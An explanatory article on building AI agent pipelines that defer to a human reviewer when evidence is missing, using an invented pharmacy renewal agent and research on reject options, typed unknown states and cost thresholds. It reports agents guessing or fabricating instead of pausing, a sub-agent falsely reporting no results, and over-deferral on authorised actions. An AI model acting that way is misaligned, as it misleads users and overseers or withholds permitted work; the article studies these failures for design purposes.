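# Designing AI agent pipelines that defer when evidence is insufficient

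## What it means for an agent to defer

An AI system defers when it passes a decision to someone or something else, usually a person, instead of making it. Any program that classifies things or answers questions can defer, but deferral matters most for AI agents, which use a language model to choose actions, such as querying a database, making a payment or changing a record, and carry them out through tools. An agent pipeline is a sequence of steps in which one or more AI models read information, call tools and take actions. The pipeline can continue or stop at every step, and its designers have to decide in advance what it does when the available information does not justify continuing.

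Take an invented example. A pharmacy service receives 1,000 requests a day for repeat prescriptions, meaning further supplies of a medicine that a patient takes long term, and an agent handles them. For each request the agent finds the patient's record, compares the drug and dose with the last prescription, looks for a recent blood test where the drug calls for one, and checks for newer medicines that might interact. Then it does one of three things:

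- renew the prescription, so that the dispensary fills it;
- refuse the request and tell the patient so;
- pass the request to a pharmacist.

An agent that refuses to renew a prescription has made a decision, just as it would have by renewing it. If the patient needed the tablets, the refusal was an error. The agent defers only when it passes the request on without deciding it.

### A wrong answer and a wrong action

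When a chatbot gives a wrong dose, the person reading it may believe it and come to harm, but they have a chance to notice the error before acting on it. An agent with access to the prescribing system removes that chance. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), a paper on why agents should pause more often, attributes this difference to three properties of action.

Many of an agent's actions are hard or impossible to undo. If an agent wrongly renews a prescription, the service can correct its record the next day, but the patient may already have taken the medicine.

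Later steps also build on earlier ones. Suppose two patients share a name and the agent picks the likelier record without confirming it. It may then run the dose, blood-test and interaction checks correctly and find no problems, but on the wrong patient's record. Small independent errors add up as well. If ten steps are each right 98% of the time, all ten are right only about 82% of the time.

The last property is the easiest to overlook. If a pharmacist hesitates and then goes ahead, a colleague can ask about that choice. But when an agent fills a gap in the evidence with an assumption, it usually leaves no record of the gap, and the log shows an ordinary renewal. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that people can't audit or correct a decision to proceed if they can't see it.

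### Abstaining, deferring and counting the errors

Abstention is declining to answer or act, whatever happens to the case afterwards. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, groups the reasons for abstaining by their source. The question may be unanswerable as it stands, because it is ambiguous or information is missing. The model may be too unsure of its answer. Or answering may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy.

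For the renewal agent, it matters whether the model is unsure or the question is unanswerable. A stronger model may help if the agent struggles to read a complicated drug history, but no model can supply the result of a blood test the patient never had. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or reasoning ability, because some real-world questions have no available answer. Better models should reduce the number of cases that need a person, but some will remain.

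An agent abstains when it declines to decide a request, and defers when it also gets the request to someone who will. An agent that stops and writes an error to a log no one is reading has only abstained. Escalation is the step that routes the deferred request to a named reviewer, here the pharmacist on duty.

Two numbers describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides without a person. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases it decides itself. For a batch of 100 renewal requests they might come out like this:

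| | Cases | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 100 | |
| Decided by the agent (renewed or refused) | 80 | Coverage: 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Decided by the agent and wrong | 4 | Selective risk: 4 / 80 = 5% |
| Passed to the pharmacist | 20 | |

Selective risk is calculated over 80 requests because the agent made no decision on the other 20. At the same rates, a day of 1,000 requests would produce 800 automatic decisions, 40 of them wrong, and 200 cases for the pharmacist. The selective risk of 5% leaves out any errors the pharmacist makes. If the pharmacist gets 2 of the 20 passed cases wrong, patients experience 6 errors in 100 requests, including the agent's 4.

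Raising coverage tends to raise selective risk. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured this trade-off in a neural network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with about 93.5% accuracy. The network answered "don't know" whenever its confidence score fell below a cut-off. With the cut-off set for a target of 1% error, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a 5% target, it answered 96% and got 4.9% wrong. The method also guarantees, with 99.9% probability in these tests, that the true error rate stays under a computed bound. But the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the cases used to set the cut-off, which is no longer true when a pharmacy takes on a new clinic that keeps its records differently.

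An agent is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it reports 90% confidence on 200 requests and gets 180 of them right, it is well calibrated at that level; if it gets only 150 right, it is overconfident. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method does not need calibration, because it uses the score only to rank cases by confidence and sets the cut-off by counting errors on labelled examples. A designer who wants to derive the cut-off from the consequences of errors does need calibrated scores.

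### The reject option

The statistical basis for deferral dates back about seventy years to Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, which studied machines that read printed characters. Worn type and noise in the equipment can corrupt these characters. Chow treated reading as a decision problem in which the designer assigns a loss to each consequence and looks for the system with the lowest expected loss. The paper also considered fixing how often the machine may reject a character and minimising the errors on the rest.

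In 1970 Chow set out the trade-off between errors and rejections in general form. Dalitz, in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, gives the resulting rule: choose a threshold t, and reject a case when no class has a probability of at least 1 − t. The reasoning takes two lines. Let a wrong decision cost 1 and a rejection cost c. If the best available decision has probability p of being right, making it costs 1 − p on average, so it beats rejection only when 1 − p is less than c, which is to say when p is greater than 1 − c. If a pharmacist's attention to one request costs a tenth as much as an error, the agent should decide only when it is more than 90% sure. (This treats a wrong renewal and a wrong refusal as equally bad, which they are not.)

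Chow's rule needs the true probabilities, but real systems have only estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when those estimates were significantly off. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, distinguishes ambiguity, where the model cannot determine the right answer from the features it has, from novelty, where a case is too unlike anything in the training data. A confidence threshold suits ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones, because a model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer on an unfamiliar case.

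Chow's rejected characters also simply left the calculation, at a fixed price each. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that in most real settings somebody must still decide the rejected case, and that person makes mistakes too. Write s = 1 when the model passes a case on and s = 0 when it decides. The older approach and theirs then minimise different sums over all cases:

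- rejection: (1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (a constant)
- deferral: (1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (the person's loss on that case)

The sums are equivalent, up to the choice of constant, if the person's loss is the same on every case. Otherwise they can lead to opposite actions. In an example from Madras and colleagues, a model is poor at spotting melanomas that lack pigment, so under the rejection rule it would pass those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction.

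If the pharmacist has time, they can phone the patient or the surgery, and so may be right where the agent could only guess. This is the usual reason to defer, and Madras and colleagues built it into their model by giving the human decision-maker information that the machine lacks.

### Fail-safe defaults

Statistics supplies a rule for when to stop, and designers can turn to computer security for an argument about what should happen when no rule covers the case. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed eight principles for designing systems that guard stored information. They credit one of these, fail-safe defaults, to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and specifies the conditions for granting it, rather than listing the conditions for denying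 it.

Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a faulty rule for granting permission tends to fail by refusing someone, which people notice quickly, whereas a faulty rule for denying permission tends to fail by letting someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They add that the designers of a large system will not have thought properly about every object, so the default will decide many cases.

Whoever writes the renewal agent's rules faces the same choice. Some blood-pressure drugs can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The rule "stop if the last potassium result was high" lets through every patient with no result on file. The rule "renew only if there is a potassium result from the past year and it is in range" stops all of those patients. The two rules treat patients with recent results identically and differ only when a recent result is missing.

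The access-control principle needs adjusting here, because denying access is the safe default in access control, but a pharmacy that refuses by default leaves people without medicine. The agent must therefore refer requests to the pharmacist by default and refuse only when it has evidence for refusing. Referral still takes pharmacists' time and makes patients wait, and Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

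### Why agents proceed

Agents don't defer unless someone builds them to. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term "compliance bias" for agents' incentive to proceed when doing so isn't justified, and they trace it to training, benchmarks and the metrics companies use to judge their products.

Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so an agent scores higher on average by guessing than by deferring whenever its guess has any chance of being right. Suppose an agent lacks a value and has a 30% chance of guessing it. The guess earns 0.3 points on average, while pausing to ask earns zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and pausing would score higher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a Model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and never fabricates with a Model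 B that is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B gets the higher score. The paper proposes changing how the dominant benchmarks score answers, because adding a few specialised tests of fabrication would leave the main incentive in place. A version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Benchmarks for agents have the same flaw. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that AgentBench scores database tasks by comparing the final state of a table with the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly scores the same as one that checks it. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, extra checking can push an agent over the step limit and leave it with no credit. They also cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains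 and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

Training can apply the same pressure more directly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that developers train the leading search agents mostly on a reward of 1 when the final answer matches the reference and 0 when it does not. When a question has a reference answer, "not enough information" therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as a fabricated answer. Where training relies on human ratings instead, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference from them. After release, companies track completion rates and the number of turns per task, and an agent that asks a necessary question scores worse on both.

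Anyone can check the scoring rules, but how far these incentives explain agents' behaviour is a matter of inference. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian concede that the link between a chatbot's tendency to please users and an agent's readiness to act is "underexamined". Their own tests complicate this explanation, since two Claude models given no safety instruction carried out fewer than a third of the actions that users had explicitly authorised. They count this as a second form of compliance bias, but it seems closer to over-deferral, in which a system hands off cases that it could have decided itself at lower expected loss.

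Training can reduce the tendency to press on. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had six small open models choose, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. They scored the choices with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights both options equally. On mathematics problems, the untrained models scored between 0.49 and 0.74. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the right choice, they scored between 0.75 and 0.89 and solved problems about as well as before. The gains were smaller on science questions, where the best score was 0.69. Instructions in the prompt did not produce reliable choices in these settings. Exam questions are also an easier test than prescriptions in one respect, because they include all the information needed to answer them, whereas the renewal agent has to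 notice what is missing from a record.

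## Defining insufficient evidence as an explicit state

An agent can notice that information is missing only if it has a list of what it needs. For each action, pipeline designers need to specify which facts the agent must know before acting and what it records when it does not know one of them. That record is the insufficient-data state, an outcome separate from yes and no that indicates that the evidence does not support a decision and why.

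### Listing what each action needs

Suppose a patient asks for more metformin, a diabetes drug that leaves the body through the kidneys and can build up if they are failing. Before the agent renews it, the pharmacy service might require it to know that:

- the request matches exactly one patient and one prescription;
- the prescription is active, meaning that the prescriber has not stopped it and its end date has not passed;
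- a kidney test from the past 12 months shows function at or above the service's limit;
- no medicine started since the last renewal interacts with metformin;
- the service allows the agent to renew this drug without a pharmacist.

Each entry should also specify where the agent looks and what counts as an answer. For example, "Kidney function is fine" is too loose and could be replaced with "The latest final result in the laboratory system, dated within 12 months", which rules out a provisional result or the patient's memory of what the doctor said.

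The list depends on the drug and the action. A moisturising cream needs no kidney test, and if the list required one, every request for cream would go to the pharmacist. Refusing a request also needs its own list.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attach the list to the tool, so the tool's required fields and documented constraints determine what counts as missing, regardless of the model's general confidence. A model might be 97% sure that a patient's kidneys are healthy because most patients' kidneys are, but the kidney test would still count as missing. They expect a small team to manage these lists for a limited set of tools in one short burst of work. Hundreds of varied tools require domain experts and someone with authority over policy. The pharmacy needs pharmacists involved from the start, since they know which drugs call for which tests. Even a careful list catches gaps only in the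 facts that its writers thought to require.

### True, false or unknown, with a reason

The agent then records each fact as true, false or unknown, and gives a reason for every unknown. The reason matters because different people can fix different gaps. A laboratory system that timed out and a patient who never had the test both leave an empty field, but retrying a minute later helps only with the timeout.

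| Reason | Example from the renewal agent | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The laboratory system holds no kidney test for this patient | Specification |
| Ambiguous | The patient asks for "my heart tablets" and takes two kinds | Specification |
| Conflicting | The surgery's record gives one dose and a hospital letter another | Verification |
| Out of date | The last kidney test is 19 months old | Verification |
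| Tool failed | The laboratory system did not respond | Verification |
| Not authorised | The service reserves this drug for pharmacists | Authority |

The right-hand column sorts the reasons into the three kinds of gap that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish. In a specification gap, the agent lacks the information to make a valid call to a tool. For example, the renewal tool needs one drug code, but "my heart tablets" could refer to either of two drugs. If the agent picks the more likely one, it makes a choice that the patient should have made.

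A verification gap occurs when the agent cannot confirm something its next step depends on. This may be the situation before it acts, as when a medicines list predates the patient's hospital stay. It may also be the result of an action, as when the agent submits a renewal and the prescribing system returns no confirmation. Submitting it again might give the patient two supplies, while moving on might leave them with none.

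An authority gap can arise even when the agent knows every fact. For example, a request for an opioid painkiller may be valid but still need a pharmacist's approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want a written policy to mark such actions in advance for each tool, because a model can misjudge which actions are sensitive and a user can persuade it to treat a risky one as routine. Each kind of gap also needs its own response, which may be asking a question, making one further check or handing the case over.

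The kind of gap the missing kidney test creates depends on the renewal tool. If the tool has a required field for the result, the call is incomplete without it, which makes this a specification gap. If the tool has no such field, it accepts the call, and the agent proceeds on an unverified assumption. Requiring the field is safer because simple code can detect an empty field but not an unstated assumption.

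Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested 120 hazardous scenarios, 54 of which involved authority gaps. They attribute this share to the benchmarks they drew on, and think missing details and unconfirmed states are probably more common in routine use. That seems right for a pharmacy, where most problems start with an incomplete record.

Models do not reliably give a reason for stopping on their own. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured how often an agent that stopped also named the specific thing it lacked. With no safety policy in the prompt, the share ranged from 49.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, as judged by another model. When code outside the agent blocked the action, the share was 100%, because the code could not issue a block without naming an unmet condition. The stated reason can still be imprecise. In one of their traces, a user asks for a $500 bonus for Sarah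 at a company with two Sarahs. The code labels the employee number "missing" and adds the two candidates in brackets, although the problem is ambiguity. A reviewer who saw only the label would look for a number, even though the system already had one for each Sarah.

### Combining facts when some are unknown

A rule usually joins several facts with AND or OR, so the pipeline needs a way to evaluate the rule when some facts are unknown. The logician Stephen Kleene published suitable truth tables in 1938, for reasoning about computations that may give no output. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* presents them with numbers: true is 1, false is 0 and the third value is ½. AND takes the smaller of two values, OR takes the larger, and NOT subtracts the value from 1.

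| First fact | Second fact | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

Replacing "unknown" with true and then with false shows why the table comes out this way. If the answer is the same both times, the unknown fact cannot affect it.

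If the agent has identified the patient and is authorized to renew the drug, three conditions from the metformin list remain. The agent may renew if the prescription is active, the kidney result is acceptable, and no newer medicine interacts with the drug. In this example, the service also allows the agent to refuse if the prescriber has stopped the drug or the prescription's end date has passed. Every other case goes to the pharmacist.

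| Active | Kidney result acceptable | No interaction | May renew | May refuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false | Renew |
| true | unknown | true | unknown | false | Pharmacist |
| false | unknown | true | false | true | Refuse |
| true | false | unknown | false | false | Pharmacist |

In the second row, a single unknown holds up the renewal, however good the other evidence looks. In the third, the prescriber has stopped the drug, so the missing kidney test doesn't affect the decision and a pharmacist would waste time tracking it down.

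In the last row, the agent defers for a different reason. The kidney result is too low for a renewal, whatever the interaction check might have shown, but the agent has no grounds for refusing either, because the pharmacist may want to lower the dose or call the prescriber. The agent should log that it has enough evidence to rule out renewal but no permission to choose what happens instead, rather than report insufficient data.

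Kleene's tables sometimes return "unknown" even when the known facts settle the answer. For example, a rule might read "the patient is pregnant and the drug is safe in pregnancy, or the patient is not pregnant and the drug is safe otherwise". If the drug is safe either way, the rule is satisfied whether or not the patient is pregnant. But if pregnancy is unknown, each half of the rule evaluates to unknown, and so does the whole, so the agent defers unnecessarily. Writing rules that use a fact only when it could change the outcome avoids this problem.

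The tables also don't define what the third value means. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes two natural readings, "neither true nor false" and "both true and false". A missing test fits the first reading, and two records that contradict each other fit the second. AND and OR treat the two cases identically, which is fine for deciding whether to stop. But the pharmacist needs to know which case it is, so the pipeline has to pass the reason along with the value.

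### How "unknown" turns into "normal"

In a typical failure, the agent looks for a kidney test, and the lookup tool returns an empty value because there isn't one. A second step, whose instructions are to list any abnormal results, writes "no abnormal kidney results". That is accurate, but the renewal step treats it as a normal test result and renews the metformin. Every component has followed its instructions, and the log contains no error.

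Code that doesn't use a language model can fail the same way. Many programming languages treat an empty value as false when they test a condition. If a field called "kidney problem" is empty, the program continues past the instruction "if there is a kidney problem, stop".

Clinical software has had to deal with this for years. HL7, which sets standards for health data, publishes a language for writing clinical rules in which a yes-or-no value can be true, false or null, meaning unknown. *Clinical Quality Language STU3 Ballot (1.3)*, an earlier draft, defines AND as Kleene does. But HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1* notes that a filter keeps only the cases that come out true. In its example, a query looks for hospital stays of at least 120 days. A stay with no recorded dates comes out as null, so the filter drops it along with the short stays. A language can therefore handle unknowns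 correctly in its logic and still discard them when it filters the results.

Typed outputs prevent much of this. A typed output has a form that the designers declare in advance and that code can check. Instead of returning a number or nothing, the lookup tool must return either a known result, with its value, date and source, or an unknown one, with its reason. For the missing test it might return:

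```
fact:        kidney_result
status:      unknown
reason:      missing
looked_in:   laboratory system, past 12 months
checked_at:  09:14 today
needed_for:  renew_prescription
```

This record contains no value, so the next step cannot read one. A programmer who forgets to handle the unknown case gets an error, in some languages before the program runs. When the agent stops, the log can include the same record. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend logging at least the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, the recovery step and its outcome. They note that without such a record, nobody can tell a sensible pause from a crash.

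A language model can fill in "status: known" and invent a plausible number, and the record will still pass every format check, because those checks cover only its structure. The code that queried the laboratory system should therefore set the status itself, and the model should not be able to change it.

### Precedents in medical reporting

Doctors who report on images and specimens have long needed a way to write "cannot tell" that readers won't mistake for "normal". Radiologists who read mammograms use the American College of Radiology's BI-RADS scale, where category 1 means negative and category 2 means a benign finding. Category 0 means incomplete, and the next step is to get more images, or earlier mammograms for comparison, before the radiologist gives an assessment. It does not imply mild suspicion or a probably normal result.

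Under the Bethesda system for reporting cervical cytology, the examination of cells from the cervix, the laboratory states whether the specimen is satisfactory before it reports a diagnosis. If the specimen has too few cells, or blood hides most of them, the laboratory reports it as "unsatisfactory for evaluation" and gives the cause. The usual next step is to repeat the test. Reporting "no abnormal cells seen" on such a slide would mistake a lack of evidence for a negative result.

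Bethesda has an exception that matches Kleene's tables. If the laboratory finds abnormal cells, the specimen counts as satisfactory, however poor it is otherwise. A specimen is negative only if all the cells that matter look normal, so one clearly abnormal finding rules out a negative result, whatever the unreadable cells might show. Finding no abnormal cells supports a negative result only when the laboratory has seen enough cells. Screening programmes for eye disease make a similar allowance for photographs that nobody can grade.

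These categories work partly because a professional reads the report and knows what each one requires, but in an agent pipeline, the next reader is often another model.

### Keeping the state through hand-offs

Large pipelines often split work between a coordinator, which talks to the user, and specialised sub-agents. If a sub-agent stops without reporting why, the coordinator has to infer the cause. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in an assistant that the e-commerce company Shopify runs for merchants. The coordinator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the sub-agents were smaller models that Shopify had fine-tuned, one to build customer lists and one to answer questions about sales and shop performance.

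One of their examples shows the metformin failure in a shop. A merchant asks for male customers between 30 and 50 years old, but the customer-list tool has no filters for gender or age. The original sub-agent searched for customers with the tags "male" and "30-50 years old", and the assistant told the merchant that it had found no such customers, when in fact the system had no way to look them up. After training, the sub-agent reported a missing capability and named the two unavailable filters. The assistant then explained this to the merchant and offered filters that do exist.

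The trained sub-agent returns one of four categories with a short reason:

- ambiguous query, where the request could mean several things;
- insufficient input, where the meaning is clear but a detail is missing;
- missing capability, where the sub-agent cannot do what the user wants;
- misrouting, where the request belongs to another sub-agent.

To teach this, Xie and colleagues had people label 1,202 requests, of which 602 called for abstention. They used those labels to tune the instructions for four AI judges, then ran the judges on a larger set of real requests. A request entered the training data as an abstention only when all four judges agreed on the category. The final set had 13,853 examples, including 1,086 abstentions.

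On 4,000 test requests, the original sub-agents gave a correct response 68.5% of the time. Describing the four categories in the prompt raised this to 70.5%, and training raised it to 78.9%. Almost all of the gain came from the customer-list sub-agent, which improved from 61.9% to 82.7%, while the sales sub-agent stayed at about 75%. The judges had marked 23.8% of customer-list requests as needing abstention, against fewer than 2% of sales requests. A sub-agent that always answers will therefore fail on nearly a quarter of customer-list requests, however well it writes queries. A valid format is also weak evidence of a correct response, since 92.7% of the original customer-list sub-agent's outputs were well formed but only 61.9% were correct.

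Xie and colleagues then ran the new version alongside the existing system in June 2026 and had outside experts grade 2,000 requests. The experts rated 84% of the new system's sessions successful, compared with 71.5% of the old system's. When the sub-agents abstained, they were right to do so 93% of the time, but they abstained on only 70% of the requests where they should have. If 100 renewal requests a day had a gap in the evidence and the agent abstained at the same rate, 30 would go through as though nothing were missing. That is a strong reason to check required fields in code and to use trained abstention for the gaps that code cannot detect.

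Every version of the sub-agent that learned to abstain also gave a reason, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of stopping from the benefit of explaining. The categories were also hard to tell apart. On the human-labelled abstentions, the four judges identified missing capability correctly at least 85% of the time, but their accuracy on ambiguous queries ranged from 33.3% to 83.3%, and they often confused these queries with insufficient input. Code can check whether a test is absent, whether it is 19 months old or whether a system timed out, so code should assign those reasons. The model still has to judge ambiguity and conflict, and reviewers should treat its labels for those as hints.

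Shopify's categories suit one company's assistant, but agents from different suppliers need a shared vocabulary to work together. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes one for teams of people and agents. An agent can declare an abstention and label it as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or an authority boundary. CHAP requires a considered "I should not decide this" to look different from silence, a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer. It also suggests watching the abstention rate, because a high one may point to missing tools or unclear policies. The protocol is a draft, and the paper lists empirical evaluation among its future work. The "insufficient evidence" label is also broad. It would cover a missing test, an old test and two contradictory letters, so the renewal agent would still need its own more specific reasons within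 that label.

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google launched in 2025 for passing tasks between agents, is much more mature. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. Every task has a state, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* separates "input required" from "completed", "failed" and "rejected". If the renewal agent asks a laboratory's agent for a patient's kidney result and the laboratory has two patients with that name, the laboratory's agent can set the task to "input required" and attach a message asking for a date of birth.

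The choice of state determines whether a task can resume. "Input required" interrupts the task, whereas "failed" ends it, and Ghumare notes that sending another message to a finished task produces an error. If the laboratory's agent reports the name clash as a failure, the renewal agent has to start again instead of supplying the date of birth and continuing. A separate state, "authentication required", covers an agent that lacks credentials, and an earlier version of the specification from Google recommends that the agent also describe the credentials it needs. Drafts of two related protocols also distinguish work that needs input from work that is complete. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, has separate result types for "complete" and "input required", and AG-UI, which connects agents to user interfaces, forbids reporting a run that stopped to ask a question as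 a success.

None of these states describes the evidence. If the laboratory's agent searches properly and finds that the patient has never had a kidney test, no further input will help, and "completed" is the correct state for the task. But the renewal agent still has no evidence of how well the patient's kidneys work. The completed task's answer must therefore include the typed record, with its "unknown" status and the reason for it, and the renewal agent must read that record before treating "completed" as permission to continue.

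## Setting thresholds when errors have unequal costs

The right decision can be unclear even when every required fact is on file. Suppose a patient asks for more blood-pressure tablets and mentions feeling dizzy lately. The prescription is active, the blood test is recent and in range, and no newer medicine interacts with the drug. The dizziness might mean the dose is too high, or it might be unrelated. The agent has to judge how likely a renewal is to be safe. The probability needed to approve it depends on how harmful it would be to renew an unsafe prescription compared with deferring a safe one.

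### The expected cost of each action

Let p be the probability that renewing is safe. We assume for now that the right action is always either to renew or to refuse, that right decisions cost nothing, and that the pharmacist is never wrong. One pharmacist review costs 1 unit. In this example, a wrong renewal costs 100 units, because the patient may take a medicine that harms them. A wrong refusal costs 10, because the patient goes without the medicine until someone corrects the mistake.

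The expected cost of renewing or refusing is the cost of a mistake multiplied by its probability, while a review always costs the same:

- renew: 100 × (1 − p)
- refuse: 10 × p
- pass to the pharmacist: 1

Renewing costs less than a review when 100 × (1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 0.99. Refusing costs less than a review when 10 × p is below 1, which means p is below 0.10. Everything in between should go to the pharmacist.

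| p | Renew | Refuse | Review | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 0.2 | 9.98 | 1 | Renew |
| 0.97 | 3 | 9.7 | 1 | Review |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.05 | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | Refuse |

The agent should defer to the pharmacist even when it is 97% sure. If it renewed 100 such requests, about three would be wrong, at a total cost of 300, while having the pharmacist review all 100 would cost only 100.

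Without a pharmacist, the agent would have to either renew or refuse. Both actions have an expected cost of 9.09 when p is 100/110, or 0.909, so the agent would renew above that point and refuse below it. At any other value of p, the better action has a lower expected cost, so a review that costs more than about 9.1 is never worthwhile. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the general formula for this ceiling, which is the product of the two error costs divided by their sum.

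These thresholds apply only once every required fact is known, so a request with a missing kidney test still goes to the pharmacist, however high p is.

### How each cost moves the thresholds

Changing one cost at a time shows what each of them controls.

| Costs | Refuse below | Renew above |
|---|---|---|
| As above: 100, 10 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| A wrong renewal costs 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| A wrong refusal costs 50 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
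| A review costs 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The cost of a wrong renewal affects only the renewal threshold, and the cost of a wrong refusal affects only the refusal threshold, because the agent compares the expected cost of each action with the cost of a review. The cost of a review affects both thresholds, so when reviews become more expensive, the agent should renew and refuse more requests without one.

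A review may also cost more for some patients than for others, and Hu's formulas allow for this. If waiting adds one unit of cost when the patient needs the medicine and nothing when they don't, the renewal threshold falls to 0.980 and the refusal threshold rises to 0.111.

Chow's rule is the special case in which both kinds of error cost 1 and deferring costs c. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) has the system answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and defer in between. The same paper notes that the system doesn't need the exact probability. If c is 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to yes.

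That helps less when the threshold is 0.99. If the agent estimates 0.995 and the truth is 0.985, it calculates the expected cost of renewing as 0.5 instead of 1.5, so it renews a request it should have deferred. Chow's rule has the same weakness when probabilities are inexact, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes using several thresholds tied to the classes instead. A pharmacy could similarly tune its renewal and refusal thresholds separately, using past requests with known outcomes.

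### Gathering more evidence first

The agent can often look something up for less than a pharmacist's review would cost. Doctors have a similar option when they can order a test before deciding whether to treat. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for that choice, both set on the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats without testing. Between them, the doctor orders the test and uses the result to decide. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

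Suppose the renewal agent can query the hospital's records at a cost of 0.2, mostly in delay. The query never flags a safe request, but it misses one unsafe request in ten. A flag sends the request to the pharmacist, and a clean result lets the agent renew. At p = 0.97 the expected cost is:

- 0.2 for the query;
- 0.03 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.3 for unsafe requests that it misses;
- 0.03 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.027 for reviewing the ones it flags.

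The total is about 0.53, compared with 1 for going straight to the pharmacist and 3 for renewing at once. The query has the lowest total of the three options when p is between about 0.927 and 0.998. The agent should renew without checking when p is above that range, and go straight to the pharmacist when p is below it, down to 0.10. At p = 0.90, for instance, a clean result would raise p only to 0.989, so the pharmacist would have to review the request anyway.

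Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds lead doctors to test too little. Pauker and Kassirer treat every test as positive or negative with fixed error rates, but many tests return a number, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. An agent that receives a kidney result only as "in range" or "out of range" loses information in the same way, since a result just inside the limit is less reassuring than one well inside it.

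The agent may also be able to run several checks in turn. Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis after Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met a problem of this kind at a wartime research group at Columbia University, as Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), describes a rule in which the investigator decides in advance how much risk of each wrong choice to accept, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The most common use was deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of goods.

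Wald's test uses the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the observations are under one hypothesis than under the other. In the pharmacy, a clean query result is ten times as probable for a safe request as for an unsafe one, so it multiplies the odds of safety by ten. At p = 0.97 the odds are about 32 to 1, and one clean result raises them to 323 to 1, or p = 0.997. Renewing then has an expected cost of 0.31. A second check of the same quality would lower that to 0.23, so the agent should check again. After another clean result, the expected cost of renewing is only 0.03, and a further check would cost more than it could save.

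This works only if the checks fail independently. If two systems copy the same out-of-date medicines list, a clean result from the second adds nothing to the first.

Each step of an agent's work has a cost as well. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for a junior agent that can pass its task to a more capable senior one. If the senior agent is always right, the junior should escalate when its chance of being right is below:

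1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error) + (cost of the remaining steps ÷ cost of an error)

If the renewal agent has ten steps left at 0.05 each, its threshold rises from 0.99 to 0.995. The agent should therefore hand over most readily at the start, when doing so saves the most work. The formula compares handing over now with finishing alone, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the next step will resolve the uncertainty.

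### Where the costs come from

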